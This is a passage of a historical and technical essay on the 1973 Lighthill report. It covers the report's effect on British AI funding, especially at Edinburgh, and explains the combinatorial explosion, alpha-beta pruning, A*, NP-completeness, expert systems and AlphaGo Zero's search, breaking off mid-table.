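Lighthill submitted his report about three months before the official review appeared, although Michie describes the report as subsequent to the review. Michie also says that Flowers had already read a draft of the review when he turned to Lighthill. If so, Flowers was seeking a second opinion on advice he knew to be favourable.

### Objections to Lighthill's method

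In the paper symposium by Lighthill and colleagues, Michie complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their views. He said McCarthy, Minsky and Nilsson were among the fifty or so names in the report only because Lighthill had read their work. He also objected that Lighthill gave no references for others to check, and he doubted whether an outsider could overcome his inexperience and professional biases in so short a time. Agar found that Michie was still making such complaints in the 1980s.

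Michie seems to have been right about the Americans. Lighthill's wording allows for it, because he said he owed his view to published work as well as letters and conversations. The omission was serious because the United States did most of the research in the field. However, it probably affected his explanation more than his assessment of the results, since McCarthy also considered them modest. McCarthy could have told him that the central research aimed to understand problem solving in general. Lighthill might still have rejected that aim, but he would have had to argue against it.

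The lack of references did more damage. Lighthill wrote, for example, of "a widespread feeling" that progress in category B, his bridge category, had been even more disappointing than in the other two. A reader can't tell whether he meant a feeling among AI researchers, their rivals for grants, or just the people he happened to meet. McCarthy also noticed that the report named many authors but no specific papers, so anyone who thought Lighthill had misjudged a line of work had to guess which publications he meant.

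Michie's accounts of the visit to Edinburgh are not entirely consistent. In 1973 he suggested that Lighthill should have asked to see the robotics research, which implies that Lighthill did not. In 1990 he wrote that Lighthill did ask to see the robot, but did not want anyone to operate it or explain the system. In both accounts, Lighthill judged robot building without seeing Britain's best-known robot operate.

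Michie objected more broadly to the British habit of asking an expert in some other field. He contrasted Lighthill with the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the American National Academy of Sciences had set up under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. ALPAC's 1966 report led the United States to stop supporting machine translation. Pierce and several other members knew the technology well. Michie argued that, whether or not their recommendation was right, researchers at least had confidence that the committee had not reached it superficially.

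The comparison does not entirely help Michie's case. ALPAC's experts were about as severe as Lighthill, an outsider, and their verdict was just as hard on people who depended on grants. Michie conceded that a careful procedure can go wrong. Before the First World War, a British subcommittee under Lord Esher sifted documents and cross-examined witnesses, and the government then abandoned aeroplanes in favour of balloons. Esher soon had to tell the Cabinet that this had been a serious mistake.

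Lighthill had meant his personal view only to help lay members of the Council prepare for specialist reports. Two months was a reasonable time for that, but too short to settle the future of a field. If the SRC used the report that way, Flowers and the SRC bear much of the responsibility.

### Why was the verdict so harsh?

Agar's explanation is that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. According to an obituary that Agar cites, Lighthill held back his founding paper on jet noise for sixteen months in the early 1950s to rewrite it in a form that engine designers would understand. He later told colleagues that a successful school of applied mathematics needs some members in close contact with the places where people use its work. In 1966 he served on a panel reviewing Culham Laboratory, the British centre for nuclear fusion research.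 He and Frank Jones, who had moved from government research to the electronics company Mullard, wrote a minority report, in which Agar sees the same principle. Someone with these views was almost bound to dislike Category B, which Lighthill defined partly by its lack of practical use.

The historian of science James Fleck had offered a different explanation in 1982. He saw the report as a defence of established disciplines against a newcomer. AI had drawn talented people and much publicity, and its researchers did little teaching. As Agar quotes him, this "attracted hostility from other departments weighed down with heavy teaching responsibilities". Lighthill's forecast would have suited those departments, because it divided the worthwhile parts of AI among control engineering, computer science, psychology and neurobiology.

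Both explanations account for the attack on category B, so category C is a better test. Lighthill described C as the pursuit of knowledge "for its own sake" and approved of it. A strict preference for practical work doesn't explain his approval, but loyalty to established sciences might. But AI didn't threaten Lighthill's own subject, and he later welcomed a large government programme that included AI, which would be odd if he mainly wanted to hold the field back.

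Agar himself raises a further difficulty for his explanation. Fleck had described Michie's team projects as directed at goals with possible industrial uses. In 1969 Michie and Howe had also founded Conversational Software Ltd to sell POP-2, a programming language that Edinburgh researchers had designed for AI. Howe thinks the company was probably the world's first to come out of an AI laboratory. Agar asks whether Lighthill was unaware of this practical side or chose to set it aside. The question can't be answered from the published report, which lacks the comments on British groups.

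Lighthill's standard was perhaps a little broader than usefulness. He wanted research to be tested against something outside itself. Automation had to satisfy a user and compete with conventional engineering, and a model of the brain or mind had to agree with experimental data. He could see no equivalent test for a robot that stacked bricks. This interpretation explains his approval of C and is consistent with most of what Agar found. It also fits Fleck's account, since established disciplines usually have the users and the experimental data.

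His own experience probably also contributed. He chaired the steering committee of a publicly funded unit for experimental map-making, and he mentioned in the report that organising geographical data had turned out to need quite specialised techniques. That would have made a general theory of how to organise knowledge seem unlikely to him.

### What happened to British research

After the report, the SRC supported A and C separately. In 1990 Michie called this a "shotgun divorce" between the engineering and psychological sides of the field, though he had proposed something similar in his 1973 comment. He wanted the SRC's Engineering Board to fund the side of AI that leaned towards A and its Science Board to fund the side that leaned towards C, and said that separate provision would "reflect scientific reality". But he wanted the two boards to support one subject, including the research in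 the middle. He therefore saw the main harm as neither side having a reason to pay for work that belonged to both, rather than the separate budgets themselves.

Michie says that the project to build Edinburgh's robot lost its support in February 1973, about two months before the report came out. Public reaction to the report cannot have caused that decision, but Flowers had received Lighthill's text almost a year earlier.

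The School of Artificial Intelligence did not last much longer. Its senior members were still at odds, and the University Court appointed a committee under Norman Feather to review all of Edinburgh's AI work. In 1974 the committee recommended that the university keep AI research but reorganise it. The university replaced the School with a single Department of Artificial Intelligence under Bernard Meltzer, a specialist in automated reasoning, and moved Michie into a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. The reorganisation broke up Michie's old group, but it also gave Edinburgh a department named for artificial intelligence the year after Lighthill had questioned whether the field existed.

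Williams and colleagues count only four academic staff in the new department in 1979, partly because two of its leading theorists, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, moved that year to the university's computer science department and so stayed at Edinburgh. Howe and Michie describe the lean years mainly through people and projects and give no series of annual grants, so it is hard to say how deep the cuts were. Michie wrote that funding collapsed, that most of the researchers who lost their livelihoods found places overseas, and that the most gifted tended to leave first. He was not a neutral witness, but his last claim is plausible, since gifted researchers usually find it easiest to get jobs abroad.

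Those who stayed did some very good work. David Warren developed a version of Prolog, a language in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for what follows from them. In 1977 he and two colleagues described a compiler for it on the DECsystem-10, the type of American computer that Michie had told the SRC was essential. Alan Bundy's group wrote a program that solved school-level mechanics problems stated in English. It used rules about how to reason, as well as rules about mechanics, to limit the search. Geoffrey Hinton, later one of the founders of modern deep learning, completed his doctorate at Edinburgh under Longuet-Higgins in 1977. The department also began to teach undergraduates in 1974, which its predecessors had not done. This made it more like the university's other departments and partly addressed the resentment Fleck described.

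AI also survived elsewhere. Sussex had been one of the two main British centres before the report, and it gained one of Edinburgh's founders when Longuet-Higgins moved there. Essex kept a group too. Some histories say that the government ended support in all but two universities, while others name three survivors: Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. The difference may depend on what counts as support, since a university can keep paying a lecturer after a research council has refused a grant.

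Lighthill also did not call for a halt to AI research, since he expected categories A and C to make good progress. But his prediction that category B would lose its funding came close to a recommendation, because his readers controlled the money. In a 1986 interview he described his purpose more openly, as "damping down the enthusiasm" for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists. He wanted to free both groups for the development he thought they needed. Michie replied that taking away people's jobs and equipment was a strange way to free them.

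### How much did the report cause?

The best evidence that Lighthill's report caused the AI winter in Britain is the SRC's own review of June 1972. Before his report took effect, a panel of computing professionals had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence, and according to Michie the plan was on its way to being carried out. After the report, Britain had no major national effort in AI until the 1980s. Lighthill's reputation probably made it much easier to set aside the panel's advice, because few Council members could judge the technical arguments and he was one of Britain's most eminent applied mathematicians.

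The SRC's preliminary steer makes the report's effect harder to judge. If Flowers already had doubts about the field, he might have resisted the expansion anyway, and Lighthill's report may have given him reasons for something he was inclined to do. Michie recalled that some influential members of the scientific establishment disagreed with Lighthill, including Sir Eric Eastwood, chief scientist of the General Electric Company and a member of the SRC's Council. The report made a cut easier to defend but not inevitable, and without it the panel's plan would have had a much better chance.

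The Edinburgh school would probably have split even without Lighthill's report, because its founders disagreed so badly. Gregory had left before Flowers wrote to Lighthill, and the university had already reorganised the groups once because the founders could not work together. Howe gives their continuing quarrels as the reason for the Feather committee. Lighthill's criticism must have weakened Michie's position, since Michie was the person most closely identified with robots, and it may also have persuaded the university to act sooner.

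These two causes were also connected. Edinburgh was the largest target for anyone who wanted to cut spending on AI, and its disputes weakened the claim that AI was one subject. A more united group would have been better able to defend the panel's plan.

### The American cuts

Some accounts give the report a much wider effect. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, an abstract for a talk, Bundy (2019) says that the report led to drastic funding cuts worldwide. Bundy arrived at Edinburgh in 1971 and remembers the period vividly, but this claim is hard to accept. The abstract also dates the SRC's invitation to 1973, about two years too late.

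American AI research had its own funding troubles, and those that came before Lighthill's report could not have been caused by it. The ALPAC report ended most support for machine translation in 1966. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct relationship to a military function. The department was the main sponsor of American AI, so the amendment put pressure on the kind of open-ended research that Lighthill would later criticise.

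American researchers noticed the report. Agar lists a letter to Flowers in May 1973 from Nilsson and ten others at four American institutions, and another in June from Charles Rosen of the Stanford Research Institute. Howe believes that the academic establishment in the United States also lost some confidence in AI because of Lighthill, though less than in Britain. That is plausible, since officials who already wanted to save money could cite a distinguished foreign critic. But the SRC had no control over American budgets, and these accounts do not show that any particular American programme ended because of the report.

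Michie was more cautious than Bundy on this point. He accepted that depriving the young field of funding in Britain might not have harmed its development in America or Japan. But he complained that this was no comfort to the British, who had spent ten years building up the field and whom Lighthill had meant to help.

### The Alvey programme

British policy changed in the early 1980s, largely because the Japanese government had announced its Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer for AI. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which brought companies and universities together for research in information technology. AI was only one of several areas that shared the programme's £350 million. Practical successes, above all expert systems, had also improved AI's reputation. These programs apply specialists' knowledge to tasks such as diagnosis.

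The programme called its AI component "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". Michie thought officials had invented this name to avoid the words "artificial intelligence", and that avoiding them made machine learning harder to include. The officials could justify planning and search as operations research, and logic programming without mentioning AI, but supporters of machine learning would have had to defend the sort of research that Lighthill had discredited. If Michie is right, the report was still influencing, a decade later, which parts of AI the government would fund. But he may be too suspicious of the officials' motives, because "knowledge-based" was also a reasonably accurate description of the expert systems that had attracted industry.

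The department at Edinburgh grew quickly. Howe says that it used the programme and related initiatives to go from 4 academic staff to 15. It worked with companies on robots, machine vision and language processing. A separate institute for applying AI opened in 1983, and over its first ten years it had about twenty technical staff and an annual turnover just short of £1 million. Michie had left by 1983, when he co-founded the Turing Institute in Glasgow.

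Edinburgh's research in the years when funding was scarce also contributed indirectly to the revival of British AI. According to Howe, Warren's version of Prolog strongly influenced the Fifth Generation project, and competition from that project prompted the British government to fund AI again through Alvey. The revival was aimed at industrial uses, as Lighthill would have wished. But it drew on work by people who had continued their research after his report, and Britain had fewer of them than it might have had.

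### The letters of 1982

In October 1982, while the government was considering the new programme, Needham and the Cambridge mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI research. Among other things, they recommended strengthening Edinburgh with a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities". That month, John Kingman, who chaired the research council (by then renamed the Science and Engineering Research Council), wrote to Lighthill.

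The recommendation to spend more at Edinburgh carries some weight, because Needham had agreed with most of Lighthill's report in 1972 and had no obvious reason to want more money for AI. Swinnerton-Dyer was connected with the report too, since Lighthill listed him among the people whose work or comments had helped.

Lighthill replied on 17 November. He praised the Alvey plans and complained about people who wanted AI to "dabble in the neurosciences" at the expense of British industry. He wrote that the changes that followed his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", because they let the university get on with its main work while Michie took a less central role. He blamed earlier difficulties at Edinburgh for the departures of Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, and added that Michael Swann, who had headed the university in 1972, agreed.

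Swann was also on Lighthill's original list, so Lighthill may have heard the university's side of the quarrel while he was still forming his opinion of the field. He may have been right that the department was more peaceful without Michie, and its research was certainly good. But it had four academic staff in 1979 and was not flourishing in any ordinary sense, and Needham and Swinnerton-Dyer had just told the research council that Edinburgh needed more people and better equipment.

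## What is the combinatorial explosion, and what does it rule out?

Lighthill could have been right about the science even if he harmed British AI research. His main scientific argument was about the combinatorial explosion. In the paper symposium by Lighthill and colleagues, he explained that a program's rules allow it to combine the items in its knowledge base in many ways, and that the number of these combinations grows explosively as the program stores more items. He gave no formula or worked example, but both are easy to supply.

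### How fast the possibilities multiply

A program might draw conclusions by combining facts from its knowledge base. Ten facts make 45 pairs, or 1,023 groups if the program can combine any number of facts at once. A hundred facts make 4,950 pairs but about 10^30 groups, and a computer that checked a billion groups a second would need about forty trillion years to check them all.

How fast the number of combinations grows depends on the rule for combining facts. The number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of facts, which a computer can usually handle, whereas the number of groups of any size doubles with each added fact. Only some combinatorial expressions grow explosively, although Lighthill wrote of the explosive growth of "any combinatorial expression".

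Search trees do. If a program has *b* options at each step and looks *d* steps ahead, the number of sequences is

*b^d*

*A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives an average *b* of about 35 for chess. A full search eight half-moves deep (four moves by each player) ends in 35^8, or about 2.3 trillion, positions. At a million positions a second, far beyond any computer of 1972, choosing a single move would take 26 days.

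A machine a thousand times faster could look only about two half-moves further in the same 26 days, because each additional half-move multiplies the work by 35, and two multiply it by 1,225. This is what Lighthill meant when he wrote that the explosion rapidly cancels out the advantages of more computer power.

### Pruning that loses nothing

A program doesn't have to examine all those positions to make the same choice. Suppose it is choosing a move for White and has found that the first candidate wins a pawn, even against Black's best replies. It turns to the second candidate and finds that one of Black's replies captures White's queen for nothing. It can drop the second candidate without examining Black's other replies, because the move is already worse than the first and any stronger reply would only make it worse still.

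This method is called alpha-beta pruning. As the program searches, it keeps track of two limits. Alpha is the score that one player can already be sure of, and beta is the score that the opponent can hold that player to. The program skips a branch only when nothing in it could affect the decision, so it finds a move exactly as good as a full search to the same depth would with the same evaluation function.

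In the best case, the number of final positions the program has to examine is

*b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1*

where the brackets mean that *d/2* is rounded up in the first term and down in the second. To see why, consider what the program must establish. It has to show that White can get at least a certain score, which requires one good move for White at each turn but every possible reply by Black. With eight half-moves, Black has 35 options at each of four turns, which makes 35^4 final positions. The program also has to show that Black can prevent White from getting more, which requires another 35^4 positions with the roles reversed. The line in which both players choose their best moves belongs to both sets, so we subtract one. The total is 3,001,249. At a million positions a second, the 26 days shrink to three seconds.

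Researchers knew all of this before 1972. Marsland reports that they had known since 1958 that such pruning was possible, and that Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore traced the idea further back, to McCarthy's group at MIT. *The Solution for the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, credits James Slagle and John Dixon with proving the best-case limit in 1969. Lighthill discussed chess programs at some length, but his report does not mention alpha-beta.

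However, the program achieves the best case only if it examines the strongest move first in each position, whether by luck or by a good estimate. If it always starts with the weakest, it may save nothing. Pearl also analysed trees in which the final positions have random values, and found a moderate saving. The program can search about a third deeper in the same time, as if chess had about 13 moves per position instead of 35.

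Real chess programs do much better than that, because simple rules often put a strong move first. For instance, a program can try captures early or start with the move that looked best in a shallower search. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) lists four chess programs whose search trees were 1.2 to 2.2 times the best-case size. Programs can also save work by recognising positions already reached through a different order of moves. In the chess program that Plaat and colleagues tested, this cut even the best-case tree to about a quarter of its size at a depth of nine half-moves.

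The growth is still exponential. Alpha-beta roughly halves the exponent in the best case, so a machine a thousand times faster can search almost four half-moves deeper instead of two. This is a large improvement, but not enough to search chess to the end of the game.

### Searching with an estimate

Alpha-beta is for games with an opponent. For problems such as planning a route, the most important early method was the Shakey team's A*, which adds the distance travelled to an estimate of the distance left.

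A problem can have a huge number of possibilities without being hard, as route-finding shows. A city whose streets form a square grid, twenty blocks on each side, has only 441 crossings but about 138 billion equally short routes between opposite corners. A program that listed routes would waste most of its time. A* only has to store the best route it has found to each crossing, and with a suitable estimate of the remaining distance, it never needs to process a crossing twice.

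In *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) proved that A* finds the shortest route if its estimate of the remaining distance is never too high. They also proved that, apart from ties, any other method that guarantees the shortest route and has no more information than A* must examine every point that A* examines. This second result requires the estimates to be consistent, meaning that the estimate at one point never exceeds the distance to another point plus the estimate from there. Straight-line distance meets this condition.

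The proof considers a town that A* examines, where the distance so far plus the straight-line distance to the goal is less than the length of the best route. Given what the program knows, an even shorter route could run through that town. A rival method that ignored the town might still find the shortest route on this map, but it would give a wrong answer on another map that fitted the same information, so it could not guarantee the shortest route.

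Needham cited this theorem, and it is a good counterexample to Lighthill's suspicion that there were no general principles for using heuristics. It applies to any problem that can be described as finding the shortest path through a graph, and it shows exactly how partial knowledge saves work. The estimates also don't require the separate human judgement about each point that Lighthill had supposed, because one formula for straight-line distance works for every town on every map.

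But the theorem also partly supports Lighthill, because it sets a minimum on the number of states a search must examine. In many problems, the number of states explodes along with the number of paths. Ten blocks can form a single tower in about 3.6 million orders, and twenty blocks in more than two quintillion. If A* has to examine a billion states with a given estimate, no other method with the same information and the same guarantee can avoid doing so. To reduce the search, the programmer needs a better estimate or a weaker guarantee.

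Hart and colleagues discussed the second option. If a town lies *x* miles east and *y* miles north of the goal, the straight-line distance is the square root of *x² + y²*. A programmer could instead use *x + y*, which is easier to calculate but sometimes higher than the true road distance. The search will often be shorter, and the program will usually still find the best route.

### Leaving possibilities out

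A chess program can take a similar risk by considering only a few plausible moves in each position. Three moves per position give just 3^8, or 6,561, sequences of eight half-moves. The table compares the number of final positions for the three approaches.

| Half-moves ahead | Full search | Alpha-beta, best case | Three moves per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 | 9 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 | 81 |
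| 6 | about 1.8 billion | 85,749 | 729 |
| 8 | about 2.3 trillion | 3,001,249 | 6,561 |
| 10 | about 2.8 quadrillion | about 105 million | 59,049 |

The danger is that the program will discard the best move. If it keeps the best move 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will keep the entire best eight-move line only about two times in three. Marsland considered such methods unreliable and advised against most of them, though he thought programmers had good reason to look for sounder ones.

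McCarthy used this problem to correct Lighthill's account of chess. Lighthill had said that people contributed to chess programs mainly through the evaluation function. McCarthy replied that experiments had shown that the choice of which moves to examine mattered even more. When a program went wrong, it had usually failed to examine a line of play rather than misjudged the final position.

Stopping early is also risky. Almost no chess search reaches the end of the game, so the program has to rely on its evaluation function at the point where it stops. Marsland describes a position in which Black is bound to lose the queen but can delay this for eight half-moves by putting four pawns, one after another, in the way of White's bishop. A program that searches exactly eight half-moves ahead may score the position as if Black had saved the queen for four pawns, when Black will lose the queen as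 well as the pawns.

A safer way to save work is to divide the problem. McCarthy listed this among the abilities any problem solver needs, whether human or machine. Suppose an eight-step task with 35 options at each step consists of two unrelated four-step tasks. Solving them separately means checking about three million sequences instead of 2.3 trillion. Few problems divide so neatly, but many divide to some extent. For example, someone planning a holiday can usually choose the flights before deciding what to pack.

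### From growing numbers to the failure of general programs

Lighthill thought the explosion defeated any program without detailed knowledge of its subject. He also expected it to return in a program for a wide field, which would have to organise and use a very large knowledge base. He reported that people who had studied the work generally thought such systems were not a realistic prospect for the twentieth century.

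Lighthill was right about search without guidance. Programs that tried to prove difficult theorems by applying rules of logic in every possible way had already failed because of the combinatorial explosion, and no plausible improvement in hardware would have made them succeed.

Lighthill was only partly right that a program needs detailed knowledge of its subject. Alpha-beta, which works in many two-player games, and A*, which works on any suitable graph, are general methods that greatly reduce the work of searching. But alpha-beta is much more effective when it tries good moves first, and A* when it has a good estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. In 1972, the move order or the estimate usually came from a person who understood the subject.

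Lighthill's claim that the explosion would return with a large knowledge base is much more doubtful. New facts create new combinations, but they also rule combinations out. Needham agreed with him that understanding ordinary text was a prime example of the explosion. A sentence of ten words with three possible meanings each has 3^10, or 59,049, possible readings, but someone who knows which meanings go together can reject nearly all of them. If each word's meaning depended only on the words beside it, a program could find the best reading by making nine comparisons for each of the nine neighbouring pairs, or 81 in total. Real sentences are more complicated, but their words rarely all depend on one another.

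The amount of work therefore depends less on the size of the knowledge base than on how many facts the program has to consider together and how easily it can find them. SHRDLU could find the relevant facts for a few blocks, but in 1972 nobody had a good general way to select them from a much larger collection. Lighthill could fairly cite this as evidence that the problem was unsolved, but it did not show that the problem would get explosively worse.

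Human beings are also evidence against Lighthill's argument. People know a great deal and solve many kinds of problems, so the combinatorial explosion cannot make this impossible for every kind of system. Lighthill's answer was that the nervous system uses specialised hardware very economically, and that ingenious software might never reproduce its ability to organise itself. But the explosion would cancel an advantage in speed alone, as it does for a faster computer, so the brain must avoid most of the search in some way. Evolution may have built in much of the guidance needed to do this. Copying that guidance might be very hard, but the difficulty would not come from the mathematics of combinations.

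### The replies of the 1970s

McCarthy objected that Lighthill treated the explosion as a fairly recent discovery. He wrote that AI researchers had recognised it from the beginning and had developed many heuristics to reduce it. The history of alpha-beta supports him. But Lighthill's complaint was that researchers had failed to recognise its implications, and they could have known about the explosion for years while underestimating it. McCarthy came close to admitting this when he regretted that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving.

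Sutherland considered the combinatorial explosion Lighthill's only serious argument against basic AI research. He accepted that a program with many options could not examine every path, and added that AI would be a dull subject if it could. For him, the interesting question was how to guide the search. He called Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could ever cope with very large knowledge bases "almost an act of faith", because nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go, or how soon.

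He had some evidence that guidance was improving. MICROPLANNER, the language in which Winograd wrote part of SHRDLU, let a program backtrack from a dead end, but the program could not easily take account of why a procedure had failed. A newer language, CONNIVER, let a program use the reason for a failure to choose what to try next. This can save a great deal of work. If a robot fails to lift a box because it is too heavy, there is little point in trying again from the other side.

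Sutherland's reply was fair, but it did not show that heuristics would succeed, and the mathematics did not settle the question either way. Lighthill could point to 25 years in which general programs had disappointed on actual problems, and Sutherland could answer that a few people with slow computers had made a start on a very hard problem.

### Hard in the worst case

At about the same time, other researchers were working out more precisely which problems are hard. Suppose an inspector wants to drive along every road in a network exactly once and return to the start, while a delivery driver wants to visit every town exactly once and return. The number of possible tours explodes in both cases, but the inspector's problem is easy. A suitable tour exists if the roads are all connected and an even number of them meet at every junction, which a computer can check quickly even for an enormous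 network. Nobody has found a similarly quick way to test whether the driver's tour exists.

Stephen Cook's *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971) showed that a quick method for answering one question in logic would provide a quick method for every one of a very large class of such problems, now called NP. The question is whether a formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true whichever of the statements in it are true or false. A method is quick if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP consists roughly of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution that shows the answer is yes. For example, a tour that the driver proposes is easy to check, even if finding one is hard.

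The obvious method is to try every combination of true and false. That takes about a billion trials for thirty statements, and the number doubles with each additional statement. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems, including the driver's, are NP-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems in NP. A quick method for one would give a quick method for all. Most computer scientists doubt that any exists, but the question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

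These results provide a firmer basis for Lighthill's concern than his own definition did. They are especially relevant to theorem proving, where he thought the explosion had done particular damage. But NP-completeness is about the worst case. If P and NP are different, no method can be quick and correct on every example of an NP-complete problem, though a method could still be quick on most of the examples that people want to solve. A formula with a hundred statements allows about 10^30 combinations of true and false, but if it begins "it is raining, or it is not raining, or", a program can recognise it as a tautology without trying any of them.

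The gap between worst and typical cases can be very large. Alpha-beta saves nothing in its worst case, yet Plaat and colleagues list chess programs that came within a factor of about two of its best case. A discouraging worst case is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use. This does not show that typical examples of NP-complete problems are easy, and some clearly are not.

Many practical tasks also do not require the best possible answer. Lighthill mentioned packing parcels into containers as a useful goal for automation, and finding the best packing is as hard as any problem in NP. If weight is the only limit, a program can take the parcels from heaviest to lightest and put each one into the first container that can still hold it. In 1973 David Johnson proved that this rule never uses more than about 22 per cent more containers than the best packing, plus a small fixed number. Some other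 problems are hard even to solve approximately, so this approach does not always work.

### What the explosion excludes

The combinatorial explosion rules out blind search as a route to general intelligence, because no computer that anyone could build would solve large problems across a wide field by working through all the possibilities. If P and NP are different, it is also true that no fast method, however much knowledge programmers put into it, can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem exactly.

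Programs can still search selectively, learn which branches deserve attention, or accept a good answer instead of the best one. To rule out these methods, Lighthill had to assume that people would always need to supply the guidance for each subject. This was a reasonable guess after 25 years of disappointing general programs, but it did not follow from the combinatorial explosion.

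## Must a program's intelligence come from people?

Lighthill had evidence for the assumption that people must supply the guidance. He reported that problem-solving programs were effective "when and only when" their programmers had drawn on a substantial amount of human knowledge about the subject. He called this a serious setback for the more extreme versions of the AI philosophy, since a program whose cleverness all came from people would have no intelligence of its own.

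### DENDRAL and chess

Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, a program that inferred chemical structures. A hydrocarbon with 20 carbon atoms and 42 hydrogen atoms can have 366,319 different structures, even if mirror images aren't counted separately, so a program must reject nearly all of them. DENDRAL did this with rules from chemists. One rule detects ketones, in which a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen sits between two other carbon groups. A mass spectrometer tends to break the molecule on either side of this carbon-oxygen pair, which has a mass of 28 and can stay with either fragment. The masses of the two possible fragments therefore add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28. Butanone, a common solvent, has a mass of 72 and produces fragments of 43 and 57, which add up to 100. If a program finds such a pair of peaks and a few other signs, it can reject every structure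 without a ketone group.

The computer did not discover any of this chemistry, and Lighthill thought chess programs depended just as much on the people who wrote their evaluation functions.

In the paper symposium by Lighthill and colleagues, Sutherland replied that the human origin of heuristics was "beside the point". He argued that how to express knowledge so that a program can use it was a scientific question, whoever supplied the knowledge. This is a good defence of the research, but it does not dispute Lighthill's description of the programs.

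McCarthy thought Lighthill had missed how difficult it was to represent knowledge in a computer. A chemist can show a student some spectra and say "look for this pattern", but a programmer has to define the pattern exactly. According to McCarthy, most AI researchers believed they had to make progress on this problem before machines could acquire much knowledge automatically. He also corrected Lighthill on chess, saying that the choice of moves to examine mattered more than the evaluation function. But people had written the rules for that choice too, so the correction only moved the human contribution to another part of the program.

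Lighthill's argument is easier to assess as three separate claims:

- The knowledge in a successful program originates with people.
- People have to enter it by hand, one subject at a time.
- The program cannot do better than the people whose knowledge it uses.

Lighthill openly made the claim about origins. His low opinion of learning programs suggests he also believed the claim about entry by hand. He did not state the claim about a ceiling, and it does not follow from the others.

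Some evidence against the last two already existed. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM had described a program that improved at draughts by playing against itself. Samuel gave it a list of features that might matter, and the program chose among them and adjusted their weights until it played better than he did. In his symposium comment, Michie listed this type of learning among AI's achievements. Lighthill named about fifty people, but not Samuel. When he remarked that nobody considered learning programs applicable to chess, he left out their success in draughts, a simpler game.

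### Expert systems

For more than a decade after the report, the most successful AI programs were ones Lighthill could have predicted. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections, contained several hundred rules from medical specialists. Under one rule, roughly, a bacterium that is round, grows in chains and takes up a certain stain is probably a streptococcus. Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's creators, agreed with Lighthill that such programs owed their power mainly to specialised knowledge. Lighthill saw this as a setback, but Feigenbaum considered it a good way to build useful machines.

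The weakness of the approach was how much labour it required. Specialists often could not say how they reached their conclusions, and programmers had to interview them at length. Feigenbaum called this the bottleneck of the field. The rules also needed constant revision. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to work out which components a customer's order required, and the company's staff had to keep rewriting the rules as the products changed. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began a more ambitious project, Cyc, whose staff typed in common-sense knowledge for decades without producing a generally intelligent program.

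However, expert systems did not support the claim about a ceiling. In a 1979 test, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They found 65 per cent of MYCIN's proposals acceptable, compared with 62.5 per cent for the best-rated of five specialists at Stanford. Ten patients are too few to show that MYCIN was better, but it did at least as well as the kind of specialists who had supplied its rules. A program can do this by applying every rule every time, which a busy doctor may not do.

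DENDRAL's companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, also provided a counterexample to the claim about entry by hand. It took spectra of known compounds and looked for rules that would explain them. In 1976 its developers published rules it had found for three related families of steroids, for which chemists had not reported any. However, people had still told the program what form a rule could take, and the subject was very narrow.

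### How a program can teach itself Go

Games provided much stronger evidence. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned to evaluate backgammon positions by playing against itself. After each move, the training method shifted the network's estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. A version that received only the board position was about as good as the best earlier programs. Tesauro then added features that experts considered important, and later versions came close to the best human players.

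Go was much harder, because a player often has more than two hundred legal moves and nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function. AlphaGo, a program by the British company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, in March 2016. It had first learned to imitate moves from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games.

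AlphaGo had used two networks to guide its search. A policy network gave each legal move a probability of being the right one, so that the program could concentrate on a few. A value network estimated who would win from a position, so that the program did not have to play every line to the end. AlphaGo Zero combines them in one network with two outputs. To choose a move, it repeats these steps:

1. It starts from the current position and follows moves through its search tree, using a formula to choose among them.
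2. When it reaches a position that it has not examined before, the network estimates the value of the position and the probability of each possible next move.
3. The program includes this value in the averages for all the moves that led there, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

After 1,600 rounds, which take about 0.4 seconds, it normally plays the move it has tried most often. The formula gives each move the score

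*Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)*

Here *Q* is the average value of the positions reached through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is how often the program has tried it, and *T* is the number of times it has tried all the moves from that position. The constant *c* controls how much the program explores. Suppose that *c* is 1 and the program has made 100 trials among three moves:

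| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 79 | 0.40 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.35 | 0.150 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.333 | 0.383 |

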